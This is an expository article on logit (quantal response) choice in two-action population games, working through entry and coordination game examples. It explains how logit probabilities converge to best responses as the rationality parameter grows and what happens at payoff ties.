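# Logit (Quantal Response) Choice in the Limit of Perfect Rationality: Threshold Rules and Ties in Population Games

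## Population games, best responses and the logit rule

Logit choice, which economists also call quantal response, models people who are fairly good, but not perfect, at telling which of two actions has the higher payoff. They choose the better action more often, and the larger the difference in payoffs, the more reliably they do so. The rationality parameter λ controls how sharply they respond to this difference. At λ = 0 they choose each action with equal probability. As λ grows without bound, their behaviour approaches perfect payoff maximisation, and the smooth probability of acting becomes a step: they act if acting has the higher payoff and don't if it has the lower one. This rule doesn't specify what they do when the two payoffs are equal. Such ties matter in a large population because the population's behaviour can itself push the two payoffs together.

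### Payoffs that the whole population sets

A population game has a large number of small, anonymous agents, and each agent's payoff depends on its own action and on the distribution of actions across the population. The standard example is a road network. Sandholm (2015), in *Population Games and Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics*, describes commuters who each pick a route from home to work. A driver's delay depends on the route and on how many others are on it, but not on who they are. In the simplest population games, all agents have the same available actions and the same payoff function.

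With only two actions, a single number describes the distribution. Call the first action activating; it could stand for entering a market, adopting a technology or cooperating. Let x be the share of the population that is currently activating, anywhere from 0 to 1. Activating pays F₁(x), not activating pays F₀(x), and the difference is the payoff gap:

g(x) = F₁(x) − F₀(x)

When the gap is positive, activating pays more; when it is negative, not activating does.

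A single agent has little effect on x. In a town of 1,000 people where 600 activate, one more person activating moves the share from 0.600 to 0.601. The usual model treats the population as a continuum, in which one agent can switch without changing x at all. Each agent therefore takes the payoff gap between the two actions as given. To choose, an agent needs to know only the current payoffs of the two actions, not x itself or how others will react to the switch.

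John Nash suggested this reading of equilibrium in his 1950 dissertation, in a passage that Blume (1995) quotes in *Population Games*. Nash imagines a population of participants for each position in a game, who need no "full knowledge of the total structure of the game" and learn from experience which strategies do well. This reading matters because the usual alternative, in which players understand the whole game and correctly foresee what everyone will do, is hardest to believe when there are thousands of players.

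Many population games come from ordinary two-player games. Suppose chance pairs each agent with another member of the population. An activating agent gets a from meeting another activator and b from meeting a non-activator; a non-activating agent gets c and d respectively. The expected gap is then

g(x) = (a − b − c + d)x + b − d,

a straight line in x. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, work through a prisoner's dilemma from a laboratory experiment. Two cooperators earned 7 each and two defectors earned 4 each, while a lone defector earned 12 and left the cooperator with 0. With cooperation as the activating choice, the gap is −4 − x. Cooperating costs a player 4 if nobody else cooperates and 5 if everybody does, so no share of cooperators ever makes the two actions pay the same.

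The theory requires payoffs to change continuously with x, but not linearly. Road delays, for example, barely change until a link fills up and then climb quickly. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2005), in *Evolution in Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs*, give traffic as an example that random pairing cannot capture.

### Nash equilibrium and the best-response correspondence

A Nash equilibrium of a population game is a state in which no agent could earn more by switching. Equivalently, every action that somebody uses pays at least as much as every other action. For two actions this comes down to three cases:

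- x = 0 is an equilibrium if g(0) ≤ 0. Nobody activates, and activating would not pay more.
- x = 1 is an equilibrium if g(1) ≥ 0.
- A share strictly between 0 and 1 is an equilibrium only if g(x) = 0. Both actions are in use, so neither can pay less than the other.

Every two-action game has at least one equilibrium. If g(0) ≤ 0, then x = 0 is an equilibrium, and if g(1) ≥ 0, then x = 1 is. Otherwise the gap g is positive at 0 and negative at 1, and since it is continuous, it equals zero at some x in between, which is an equilibrium. The result still holds with more actions, but Sandholm proves it with Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a much more advanced tool.

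Cianfanelli and Como (2023), in *On the Stability of the Logit Dynamics in Population Games*, call an equilibrium strict when the action in use has a strictly higher payoff than any alternative. In a two-action game with identical agents, an equilibrium can be strict only if everyone chooses the same action. In an equilibrium where some agents activate and others do not, the two actions must have exactly equal payoffs. The treatment of ties is therefore important in a population, although it can seem like a technicality for a single decision-maker.

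The same ideas look slightly different from the side of one agent. An agent who activates with probability p expects to earn

p F₁(x) + (1 − p) F₀(x) = F₀(x) + p g(x).

This is a straight line in p whose slope is the payoff gap. If the gap is positive, the best choice is p = 1. If it is negative, the best choice is p = 0. If it is zero, p drops out of the formula altogether and every probability earns the same. The best-response correspondence B collects these answers:

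- B(x) = {1} if g(x) > 0
- B(x) = {0} if g(x) < 0
- B(x) = [0, 1], the whole interval, if g(x) = 0

B is called a correspondence rather than a function because its value is a set, which here contains either one probability or all of them. At a tie, every probability of activating, from 0 to 1, is equally good. With more than two actions, any mixture of the highest-paying actions is a best response. A share x is a Nash equilibrium exactly when x belongs to B(x), that is, when the population's behaviour is a best response to itself.

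B depends only on the sign of the gap, so an advantage of a thousandth of a cent makes the choice as certain as an advantage of a thousand dollars. Its graph jumps from 0 to 1 wherever the gap changes sign, and the interval at the tie fills in the jump with a vertical segment. The general existence proof needs that segment because Kakutani's theorem requires the set of best responses to be convex.

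### The logit rule

The logit rule replaces the jump with a smooth curve. An agent who faces the gap g(x) activates with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−λ g(x))),

where exp is the exponential function and λ ≥ 0 is the rationality parameter. The formula is easier to read in terms of odds: the odds of activating against not activating are exp(λ g(x)) to 1. A zero gap gives even odds at every finite λ, and each further unit of λ times gap multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

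At λ = 0 the agent activates with probability one half, whatever the payoff gap. If the payoff from activating is 0.2 higher, the agent activates with probability 0.55 at λ = 1 and 0.88 at λ = 10, and at λ = 50 the chance of taking the worse action is about 1 in 22,000. The probability never reaches 0 or 1 at any finite λ, and infinite λ can only be treated as a limit.

Under this rule, players make a mistake less often the more payoff it loses them. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a player who expects no cooperation from anyone else faces a gap of −4. That player cooperates about one time in six with λ = 0.4 and about once in nine million with λ = 4. In what Blume calls the mistakes model, by contrast, a player errs with a fixed probability, however much payoff the error loses.

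The value of λ is meaningful only relative to the units of payoff, because only the product of λ and the payoff gap enters the formula. A λ of 10 with payoffs in dollars describes the same behaviour as a λ of 0.1 with payoffs in cents, so λ is not a fixed trait of a person. Many writers instead use the noise level η = 1/λ, where η near zero means almost perfect maximisation and a very large η means almost pure chance.

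For n actions with payoffs π₁, …, πₙ, the probability of action i is

exp(λπᵢ) / (exp(λπ₁) + … + exp(λπₙ)).

At λ = 0 every exponential equals 1, so each action has probability 1/n. As λ rises, the probability concentrates on the action or actions with the highest payoff. With two actions, dividing the numerator and denominator by the numerator gives the earlier formula. Computer scientists call this expression softmax.

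The logit rule uses exponentials because a simpler rule, which makes the probability of each action proportional to its payoff, has two defects that Goeree and colleagues point out. It breaks down when payoffs are negative, and its probabilities change when the same amount is added to every payoff. For example, it gives actions paying 1 and 2 probabilities 1/3 and 2/3, but adding 10 to both payoffs changes the probabilities to 11/23 and 12/23, although the second action still pays 1 more than the first. Under the logit rule the added 10 cancels, and at λ = 1 the first action has probability 0.27 before and after.

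The proportional rule is the simplest version of a 1959 model by the psychologist R. Duncan Luce. The study of random choice began in psychology. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Thurstone started from the observation that a person who compares the same two weights or handwriting samples on different occasions will not always give the same answer. He modelled the impression each object makes as a quantity that varies around a typical value in a normal, bell-shaped distribution. The economist Daniel McFadden applied the idea to choices such as how to travel to work. He recalled in Access Magazine that he drew on Thurstone, Luce and the economist Jacob Marschak in building what are now called multinomial logit models. Blume (1993), in *The Statistical Mechanics of Strategic Interaction*, used the rule in games, under the name log-linear choice, for large populations in which each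 player interacts directly with only a few neighbours. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, built an equilibrium concept on such rules. Their players choose noisily, expect others to do the same, and hold expectations that match what actually happens. Blume mainly wanted to know where a population ends up in the long run, while McKelvey and Palfrey wanted a model they could fit to experimental data. The two lines of work have used different symbols for λ ever since.

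### An entry game and a coordination game

Two games are enough to show most of what happens as λ grows. They differ only in whether activating becomes less or more attractive as more players activate.

In the entry game, activating means entering a crowded market. Goeree and colleagues use a congestion example in which one location pays V − p, where p is the probability that another player also goes there, and a second location pays a safe 0.5. Set V = 1.2 and let the population share x take the place of p. Entering then pays 1.2 − x, staying out pays 0.5, and the payoff gap is

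g(x) = 0.7 − x.

Entering the market pays 0.5 more than staying out when 20 percent of the population is in, 0.2 more when half is in, and 0.2 less when 90 percent is in. The two choices pay the same when the share of entrants is x = 0.7, and entering pays more below that share and less above it.

A threshold, written x̂, is a share at which the gap is zero and changes sign. The entry game has its threshold at x̂ = 0.7, and the prisoner's dilemma has none. The Hawk-Dove game, a standard model of fights over a resource, has the same shape as the entry game. In Sandholm's version, the gap in favour of the aggressive action is 1 − 2x, so the threshold is at x̂ = 1/2.

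The coordination game runs the other way. Cianfanelli and Como take a population in which activating pays x and not activating pays γ(1 − x), where γ is a positive constant. These are the expected payoffs from random pairing when two activators earn 1 each, two non-activators earn γ each, and a mismatched pair earns nothing. A choice between two incompatible technical standards fits the description, with γ measuring how good the second standard is relative to the first. The gap is

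g(x) = x − γ(1 − x) = (1 + γ)x − γ.

It rises with x, from −γ when nobody activates to 1 when everybody does. Setting it to zero gives the threshold

x̂ = γ / (1 + γ).

Here the gap is negative below the threshold and positive above it, the reverse of the entry game. If the two standards are equally good, γ = 1 and activating is the better choice once more than half the population activates. If the second standard is twice as good, γ = 2 and the threshold rises to two thirds. If it is half as good, the threshold falls to one third.

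## How the smooth curve becomes a step

In both the entry game and the coordination game, a payoff maximiser needs to know only which side of the threshold the population is on. A logit chooser also responds to how far away the threshold is, and λ determines how much distance it takes to make the choice nearly certain. To see what happens as λ grows, hold the population share fixed for now, so that the gap g is just a number. The probability of activating is

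p = 1 / (1 + exp(−λg)),

and everything depends on what exp(−λg) does.

- If g > 0, the exponent −λg falls towards minus infinity. The exponential shrinks to 0 and p rises to 1.
- If g < 0, the exponent grows without bound. So does the exponential, and p falls to 0.
- If g = 0, the odds are even at every λ, so p stays at 1/2 and its limit is 1/2 too.

The limit is a step function with a single point halfway up, at the tie. It matches the best-response correspondence wherever one action has the higher payoff. At a tie, the correspondence allows every probability from 0 to 1, but the logit rule gives one half because of the kind of noise it assumes, not because of payoff maximisation.

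This convergence is pointwise. For each gap, p gets arbitrarily close to its limit as λ grows, but the λ needed for a given accuracy can depend on the gap, and here it varies enormously.

### How fast mistakes disappear

Write |g| for the size of the gap. The probability of taking the worse action is 1/(1 + exp(λ|g|)). Dropping the 1 from the denominator makes the fraction larger, so this probability is always below exp(−λ|g|). The bound is a good one: it never exceeds twice the true value, and for large λ|g| the two are almost equal. In the entry game, a gap of 0.1 arises when 60 percent of the population has entered. At that gap the numbers are:

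| λ | λ × gap | Probability of the worse action | Exponential bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.475 | 0.905 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.269 | 0.368 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |

At λ = 1 the agent chooses the better option only slightly more than half the time, and at λ = 10 it still chooses wrongly more than a quarter of the time. Mistakes become rare only once λ times the payoff gap is well above 1.

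Extra actions give an agent more ways to go wrong. Ferraioli and Penna (2012), in *Imperfect best-response mechanisms*, study protocols, such as the one that routes internet traffic, in which each participant should repeatedly best-respond to the others. They needed to know how often a logit player would fail to do so. Suppose there are m actions and every inferior one pays at least γ less than the best. Then the probability of a mistake is at most

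(m − 1) / (m − 1 + exp(λγ)).

A mistake is most likely when one action is best and all the others are exactly γ behind it. With ten actions and γ = 0.1, the chance of a mistake can be as high as 77 percent at λ = 10, but only 0.04 percent at λ = 100. The number of actions, m, matters a lot at moderate λ but makes no difference in the limit, because exp(λγ) grows without bound while m stays fixed.

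### The region of hesitation

The agent activates with probability 0.99 when the odds exp(λg) equal 99, which happens at a gap of g = ln(99)/λ, or about 4.6/λ. By symmetry, the probability is 0.01 at a gap of about −4.6/λ. Neither action is practically certain between these two gaps. This region is about 9.2/λ wide, so each tenfold increase in λ makes it ten times narrower.

Goeree and colleagues plot the rule for payoff differences from −20 to 20. At λ = 0.2, the region of hesitation extends beyond both ends of their chart, because even an advantage of 20 gives the better action a probability of only 98 percent. At λ = 2, an advantage of 2.3 gives it a probability of 99 percent, and the curve looks much like a step.

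The gap matters to a population only through the share x that produces it. Near a threshold x̂ the gap is approximately a straight line,

g(x) ≈ g′(x̂)(x − x̂),

where g′(x̂) is the slope of the gap there. A gap of 4.6/λ therefore corresponds to a distance in the share of about

4.6 / (λ |g′(x̂)|)

on either side of x̂. The steeper the gap, the narrower the range of shares over which people hesitate.

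In games of random pairing, the gap is exactly linear in the share who activate. Gavin and colleagues (2024), in *An Analysis of Logit Learning with the r-Lambert Function*, write it as a weighted average of its value when nobody activates and its value when everybody does, so the slope is g(1) − g(0). In the coordination game with equally good standards, the gap runs from −1 to 1, so the slope is 2. At λ = 100 the region of hesitation covers shares from about 0.477 to 0.523. In the entry game the slope is −1, so the region is twice as wide, from 0.654 to 0.746.

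In the entry game at λ = 10, the calculation puts the region of hesitation between 0.24 and 1.16. A share cannot exceed 1, so the region extends to a full market. When everybody else has entered, entering pays 0.3 less than staying out, but a logit agent still enters about one time in 21.

The slope formula breaks down if the gap is flat where it crosses zero. For example, g(x) = (x − x̂)³ has zero slope at the threshold, and hesitation extends a distance of (4.6/λ)^(1/3) on either side. At λ = 1000 that distance is 0.17, compared with 0.0046 for a gap of slope 1. The region of hesitation still shrinks to zero width as λ grows, but λ must rise a thousandfold to make it ten times narrower.

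### One λ for every gap

Uniform convergence is stronger than pointwise convergence because a single λ must work for every gap at once. The logit rule converges uniformly away from the tie, since the probability of a mistake is below exp(−λδ) for all gaps of size δ or more. For example, λ = 139 keeps this probability below one in a thousand for every gap of 0.05 or more. In the prisoner's dilemma of the previous section, defecting always earns at least 4 more than cooperating, so the probability of a mistake is below exp(−4λ) whatever the share of cooperators.

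The property fails once the range includes gaps arbitrarily close to zero. Take λ = 1,000,000, which makes an agent almost perfectly rational by any ordinary standard, and a gap of one ten-millionth. Their product is 0.1, and the agent errs 47.5 percent of the time, exactly as often as an agent with λ = 1 and a gap of 0.1. A smaller gap brings the error still closer to one half. So although every fixed gap eventually becomes easy, at every λ there are other gaps for which the choice is still almost a coin flip. The largest error stays at 1/2 for all λ. (Strictly, 1/2 is the least upper bound, since the error comes as close to it as one likes without reaching it at any nonzero gap.)

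Every logit curve is continuous, and a uniform limit of continuous functions is continuous, so the curves cannot converge uniformly to a step, whatever value the step takes at the tie. For example, a step that equals one half at a gap of zero matches the logit rule there but differs from it by nearly a half at gaps very close to zero.

Gao and Pavel (2017), in *On the Properties of the Softmax Function with Application in Game Theory*, state the limit for payoff vectors with a single best action, provided that the payoffs are not too close together. This condition is unnecessary for the limit, which holds for any positive difference, but it is useful when working with a fixed λ. If 50.1 percent of the population activates in the symmetric coordination game, the payoff gap is 0.002, and an agent activates with probability 0.55 at λ = 100 and 0.99995 at λ = 5000.

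### The graph closes in on the step

Comparing probabilities at the same gap is a strict way to measure distance near a jump. A curve that rises from 0 to 1 very close to the step can still be wrong by nearly a half at some gaps, even though the two graphs look almost the same. An alternative is to treat each graph as a set of points in the plane and measure the distance between the two sets.

The graph of best responses against the gap has horizontal parts at probabilities 0 and 1, joined by a vertical segment where the gap is zero. The Hausdorff distance between this graph and the logit curve is the smallest d such that every point on either one lies within d of some point on the other. Here the distance between two points is the larger of their horizontal and vertical separations.

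Kyurkchiev and Markov (2014), in *Sigmoidal Functions*, work out this distance for the logistic curve, which they use to model biological processes that develop almost in steps. It is the value of d that solves

(1 − d) / d = exp(λd).

The curve reaches probability 1 − d exactly when the gap is d. Every point of the curve is then within d of the step graph, because the curve is within d of the floor for gaps up to −d, within d of the ceiling for gaps from d onwards, and at most d horizontally from the vertical segment in between. Every point of the step graph is also within d of the curve, because the points farthest from the curve are the two corners, and the curve passes exactly d from each of them.

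Kyurkchiev and Markov calculate d as 0.34 at λ = 2, 0.034 at λ = 100, 0.0052 at λ = 1000 and 0.00072 at λ = 10,000. They also give an upper bound of ln(λ + 1)/(λ + 1) for λ ≥ 2. The graph therefore converges to the step, but slightly more slowly than the region of hesitation narrows, because that region is always measured between the 1 and 99 percent marks, while a smaller d also requires probabilities closer to 0 and 1.

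This result depends on the vertical segment. At every positive λ, the logit curve passes through a probability of 0.75. If the graph contained only the point at one half at the tie, its nearest points would be at one half and 1, a quarter away vertically however large λ is. So the graphs of the logit curves approach the full best-response correspondence, even though each curve equals one half at the tie.

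*Time Average Replicator and Best-Reply Dynamics* (Hofbauer, Sorin and Viossat, 2009) proves a version for any number of actions. The proof starts from the exponential bound, which says that an action whose payoff is more than δ below the best has logit probability at most exp(−λδ). When δ satisfies exp(−λδ) = δ, each such action has probability at most δ. At λ = 100 this gives δ = 0.0339, close to the exact two-action distance of 0.0336.

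Hofbauer and colleagues needed the result for the replicator dynamic, a standard model of evolution in which actions that earn more than the population average gain share. They show that if all actions start with equal shares, the population at time t is exactly the logit response, with λ = t, to the average payoffs up to that time. As λ grows with time, the population's behaviour approaches a best response to its own past, even though nobody in the model calculates anything.

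### Payoffs converge even where choices do not

The gaps at which a logit agent errs most often are the gaps at which errors cost least. The expected loss, compared with always taking the better action, is the size of the gap times the probability of a mistake:

|g| / (1 + exp(λ|g|)).

With s = λ|g|, the expected loss is s/(1 + exp(s)) divided by λ. The fraction s/(1 + exp(s)) is zero at s = 0, because both options give the same payoff at a tie, and it approaches zero as s grows, because mistakes become rare. Setting its derivative to zero gives exp(s)(s − 1) = 1, so it peaks at s ≈ 1.28, where its value is s − 1 ≈ 0.28. The expected loss is therefore at most about 0.28/λ for any gap, and the payoff from logit choice converges uniformly to the best available payoff as λ → ∞.

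In the entry game at λ = 100, the greatest loss is 0.0028. It occurs when the share of entrants is about 0.013 above or below the threshold, where agents take the worse action 22 percent of the time. Agents therefore earn almost as much as perfect maximisers, though their choices near a share of 0.7 are clearly different.

Whitehouse, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Inference on Optimal Policy Values and Other Irregular Functionals via Softmax Smoothing*, met the same loss in medical statistics. They estimate how well patients would do if each received the treatment that is best for them. This involves a maximum over treatments, which has a kink wherever two treatments work equally well. The kink makes the usual confidence intervals unreliable, so they replace the maximum with the average outcome under logit weights. The loss from this smoothing is zero for patients exactly at a tie and largest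 for patients slightly to one side of it.

They also show that the loss averaged over many cases can be far smaller than the worst loss. When λ is large, few cases have a gap small enough for errors to be frequent, and the loss in those cases is small too. If the gap is equally likely to have any size between 0 and 1, the average loss is about 0.82/λ². At λ = 100 that is 0.00008, about one-thirtieth of the maximum. This faster rate holds only if near-ties are not too common, but exact ties can be arbitrarily common.

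Logit choice also has a smooth counterpart to the highest payoff itself. For payoffs u₁, …, uₙ it is

(1/λ) ln(exp(λu₁) + … + exp(λuₙ)),

which mathematicians call the log-sum-exp function. Gao and Pavel prove in one line that it is close to the maximum. Let M be the highest payoff. The sum contains the term exp(λM), and none of its n terms is larger, so it lies between exp(λM) and n exp(λM). Taking logarithms and dividing by λ puts the function between M and M + ln(n)/λ.

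The error is greatest when all the payoffs are equal. At the threshold of the entry game, both actions have a payoff of 0.5, but at λ = 100 the log-sum-exp value is 0.5069. A logit agent's average payoff there is exactly 0.5. Whitehouse and colleagues chose the logit average because an error of ln(n)/λ at every tie is generally too large for the confidence intervals they wanted.

The log-sum-exp exceeds the average payoff by exactly H/λ, where H is the entropy of the choice probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are. Entropy is zero when one action is certain and ln(n) when all n actions are equally likely. Since the log-sum-exp is never below the maximum payoff, the average payoff is at most ln(n)/λ below that maximum. For two actions this bound is 0.69/λ, well above the true worst-case loss of 0.28/λ, but the worst-case loss does grow with n. With one best action and 999 others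 that each pay 5.4/λ less, the agent takes an inferior action 82 percent of the time and loses 4.4/λ on average.

### Several best actions

With n actions the limit takes one more step. Let M again be the highest payoff, let Δᵢ = M − πᵢ be the shortfall of action i, and let A be the number of actions with no shortfall. Multiplying the top and bottom of the logit formula by exp(−λM) gives the probability of action i as

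exp(−λΔᵢ) / (A + the sum of exp(−λΔⱼ) over the inferior actions j).

As λ grows, every term in that sum goes to zero and the denominator approaches A. The numerator is 1 for a best action and goes to zero for any other. So in the limit, each best action has probability 1/A and every other action has probability zero. Cianfanelli and Como prove this for several populations at once, each with its own set of actions.

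For example, suppose three actions pay 5, 5 and 4. At λ = 1, their probabilities are 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16. At λ = 10, the third action's probability is about 1 in 44,000, and the other two each have a probability of almost one half. If the second payoff is 4.99 instead, little changes at λ = 10, where the first two actions have probabilities of 0.525 and 0.475, but at λ = 1000 the first has a probability of 0.99995.

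At a tie, the limit splits probability equally among the tied actions, so it depends on how the modeller lists them. Suppose the crowded market in the entry game has two identical doors, and the model treats each as a separate action. At the threshold three actions tie, and the limit sends two thirds of the agents into the market instead of one half, although the payoff from entering has not changed. Where entering or staying out is strictly better, listing the doors separately does not change the share who enter.

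### Greater rationality and higher stakes

The value of λ depends on the units of payoff, because multiplying every payoff in a game by c affects behaviour exactly as multiplying λ by c would. The limit can therefore describe either players becoming more rational or stakes growing larger. For example, a 20 percent tax on everything the players earn makes them choose as if λ had fallen by 20 percent.

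The two curves that Goeree and colleagues plot show this. The curve for λ = 2 is the curve for λ = 0.2 squeezed horizontally by a factor of ten, so an advantage of 2 at λ = 2 has the same effect as an advantage of 20 at λ = 0.2.

The limit of perfect rationality is also the limit of ever larger payoffs at a fixed λ, so data from one game at one level of stakes cannot show whether the players are unusually careful or have a lot to lose. To tell which, an experimenter has to change the stakes and check whether the same λ still fits.

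Holding λ constant as the stakes rise is a strong assumption. It keeps the ceiling on the expected loss at 0.28/λ, because mistakes become rare enough to offset the larger payoff gaps. An agent with λ = 10 per dollar expects to lose at most 2.8 cents on any choice between two actions, whether the stakes are one dollar or a million.

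## Where the noise comes from, and what it leaves at an exact tie

Several different accounts of behaviour lead to the logit rule. People may always choose what looks best to them while their view of the payoffs shifts from moment to moment. It may take them effort to be certain, or to find out what the payoffs are. Or they may make no mistakes but differ from one another. All of these accounts produce the same step as λ grows, but they give different reasons for the probability of one half at the tie, and fairly small changes in the assumptions replace it with another number.

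### Random shocks to payoffs

Suppose an agent sees the payoffs of the two actions as F₁ + ε₁/λ and F₀ + ε₀/λ, where ε₁ and ε₀ are random shocks, and chooses the action whose payoff looks higher. Thurstone's account of how people compare weights had this form, with normal shocks. The logit rule needs independent shocks with a Gumbel distribution, in which a shock falls below t with probability exp(−exp(−t)). The density of this distribution is a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right.

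The agent activates when ε₀ < ε₁ + λg. If ε₁ happens to equal t, the chance of this is exp(−exp(−t − λg)). The average over all values of t, weighted by the Gumbel density exp(−t) exp(−exp(−t)), is the integral of

exp(−t) exp(−exp(−t) (1 + exp(−λg))).

Substituting s = exp(−t) turns this into the integral of exp(−s(1 + exp(−λg))) over s from 0 to infinity, which is

1 / (1 + exp(−λg)).

A higher λ therefore means smaller shocks. Each one has a standard deviation of about 1.28/λ, which is 0.13 at λ = 10.

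Matějka and McKay remark in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* that nobody has a clear economic or psychological justification for assuming that shocks have a Gumbel distribution. With two actions the assumption can be weaker, because only the difference between the shocks affects the choice. The difference between two independent Gumbel shocks has a logistic distribution, a symmetric bell curve with somewhat heavier tails than the normal. Any other pair of shocks whose difference has this distribution gives the same rule. For example, the payoff from staying out could be known exactly while the payoff from entering carries a single logistic shock.

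Feng, Li and Wang (2015), in *Analysis of Discrete Choice Models*, show that the log-sum-exp function of the previous section is the expected value of the best payoff after the shocks are added, provided that the shocks average zero. At a tie it exceeds the payoff of either action because the agent picks the action with the larger shock. The agent actually receives this excess if the shocks are passing moods or tastes, but not if they are errors of perception.

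### A price on certainty

The same formula comes out of a model with no randomness in payoffs. Here the agent chooses the probability p of activating directly and maximises

p g + H(p)/λ, where H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

H is the entropy from the previous section, which is largest when the choice is even. Setting the derivative to zero gives

g = (1/λ) ln(p / (1 − p)),

so the odds of activating are exp(λg), which is the logit rule. The objective curves downwards everywhere, so this is its only maximum.

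The entropy term can be read as a reward for variety or, with the sign reversed, as a cost of control, meaning the effort of avoiding mistakes. For example, when g = 0.2 and λ = 10, an agent who always activates earns 0.2. An agent who activates 88 percent of the time earns only 0.176 from the payoffs, but the entropy term adds 0.037, for a total of 0.213.

In this version, every probability gives the same expected payoff at a tie (g = 0), so the entropy term alone determines the choice. Entropy is largest at one half, so the choice probability is one half however large λ is. Raising λ shrinks the reward for mixing towards zero, but any positive reward is enough when payoffs are equal.

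### Which rules have both derivations

Hofbauer and Sandholm (2002), in *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Fictitious Play*, proved that the match between shocks and costs extends beyond the logit rule. Their result covers any random shocks whose joint density is positive everywhere and which give choice probabilities that vary smoothly with payoffs. For any such shocks, there is a cost function V such that an agent who maximises expected payoff minus V chooses exactly the same probabilities. The cost is convex and becomes infinitely steep as any action's probability approaches zero.

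The proof is short for two actions. Let G(z) be the probability that ε₀ − ε₁ is below z, so the agent activates with probability p = G(λg). Let V be a cost with slope V′(p) = G⁻¹(p)/λ. An agent who maximises p g − V(p) sets V′(p) = g, which also gives p = G(λg). If ε₀ − ε₁ is logistic, then G⁻¹(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), and V is minus the entropy divided by λ.

With more actions, the proof uses the fact that raising the payoff of action j lowers the probability of action i at the same rate as raising the payoff of i lowers the probability of j. This symmetry makes the choice probabilities the partial derivatives of a single function, the expected value of the highest payoff after shocks are added. Hofbauer and Sandholm construct the cost from that function.

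They show that the converse fails, since with four or more actions no random shocks reproduce the choices of an agent whose cost is minus the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities. Feng and colleagues find counterexamples with three actions too. Under random shocks, raising one action's payoff can never make another action more likely, but under some cost functions it can. This cannot happen with two actions, since one loses whatever the other gains, and Feng and colleagues prove that the converse holds in that case. The slope of the cost rises from minus infinity to plus infinity as an action's probability goes from 0 to 1, so the inverse of the slope rises from 0 to 1 and is the distribution function of the difference between two shocks.

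In a two-action population game, then, we can't tell from how often people activate at each gap whether they have random shocks or costs of control. Under both accounts, p = G(λg), where G tends to 1 for large positive arguments and to 0 for large negative ones. As λ grows, p therefore approaches a step, tending to 1 at every positive gap and to 0 at every negative gap.

The shape of the noise affects how fast this happens. With the logarithmic cost, −(ln p + ln(1 − p))/λ, the agent's choice solves

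λg = (2p − 1) / (p(1 − p)).

At λg = 10 the agent takes the worse action 9 percent of the time, compared with 0.005 percent under the logit rule. At λg = 100 it still does so 1 percent of the time. The probability of a mistake falls roughly as 1/(λg) instead of exponentially.

Some choice rules give each action a weight that depends only on its own payoff, then choose actions in proportion to their weights. Hofbauer and Sandholm also show that the logit rule is the only one of these that comes from either shocks or costs. Adding the same constant to every payoff changes no choice probabilities in either model, so the ratio of two weights must depend only on the difference between the two payoffs. Only exponential weights have that property.

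### The probability at an exact tie

At a tie, g is zero, so p = G(λg) equals G(0) for every λ. This is the probability that the shock to activating is larger than the shock to not activating. Increasing the rationality parameter λ shrinks both shocks in the same proportion, so it doesn't change which is larger.

If the shocks are independent and have the same distribution, each is equally likely to be larger, so the agent activates with probability 1/2. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, show that this result holds more generally whenever swapping the two shocks leaves their joint distribution unchanged. With two actions, even this condition is stronger than necessary. For example, independent normal shocks with mean zero also give probability 1/2 when their variances differ, because the difference between the shocks is still symmetric around zero.

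Other shocks give other entry probabilities at a tie. Suppose the payoff from staying out is certain, while the payoff from entering carries a Gumbel shock shifted to have mean zero. The agent then enters at a tie only 43 percent of the time, because the shock is skewed, with most draws slightly below the mean and a few far above it.

Goeree and colleagues give an example in which the agent favors one action at a tie even though the two shocks have the same distribution. Let ε₀ be uniformly distributed between 0 and 20, and let ε₁ be ε₀ + 2, minus 20 if that sum exceeds 20. Then ε₁ is also uniformly distributed between 0 and 20, but it is larger than ε₀ by 2 with probability 0.9 and smaller by 18 with probability 0.1. At a tie the agent therefore activates with probability 0.9 for every λ. If the shocks had the same distributions but were independent, the probability would be 0.5.

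The dependence between shocks is hard to learn from payoffs. *Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs* (Gui and Taşkesen, 2025) describes a retailer who picks one price each period and observes the profit only at that price. After enough periods the retailer knows how profits vary at each price, but not whether a good period for one price would also have been good for another. In the example above, payoff records alone could not distinguish a tie probability of 0.9 from one of 0.5, because each shock on its own has the same distribution in both cases. Distinguishing them would require observing what people choose when the payoffs are nearly equal.

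Dependence also explains why listing two identical doors separately sent two thirds of the agents into the market at the threshold. Each door had its own independent shock, so the market had two chances of a high draw. If both doors share a single market shock, half of the agents enter, and the doors still tie with each other after the shock. Gui and Taşkesen allow for such cases by letting the response be a set that contains every way of splitting the tie. Here the split between doors does not affect how many agents enter.

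Goeree and colleagues require that the better action be the more likely choice, however small its advantage, and that choice probabilities change continuously with payoffs. With two actions, the probability of activating must then be above 1/2 at every positive payoff gap and below 1/2 at every negative one, so it must equal 1/2 at a tie. These are reasonable assumptions about noise, but perfect rationality does not itself require 1/2, since an agent who activates 90 percent of the time at a tie loses no payoff.

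### Default weights from costly information

Matějka and McKay obtain a logit rule that does not satisfy this requirement, from a model in which an agent makes the best use of limited attention. The agent does not know the payoffs but has beliefs about them, and can learn more at a cost. This cost is proportional to the expected fall in the entropy of those beliefs, which is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions the agent needs to ask. Let 1/λ be the cost per unit. (Matějka and McKay write λ for this cost.) The agent decides what to find out, sees the result and takes the action with the higher expected payoff.

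It never pays to buy two different messages that lead to the same action, so the best strategy comes down to choosing how likely each action should be in each state of the world. With two actions, the probability of activating when the true gap is g is

q exp(λg) / (q exp(λg) + 1 − q),

where q is the probability of activating averaged over everything the agent thinks possible. This number q is a default weight. It multiplies the odds by q/(1 − q), so an action that looked good before any learning keeps an advantage. If the two actions look interchangeable beforehand, q is 1/2 and the ordinary logit rule returns.

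For any default weight q strictly between 0 and 1, the choice probability approaches the same step function as λ grows. At a tie, the exponential equals 1, so the probability is q.

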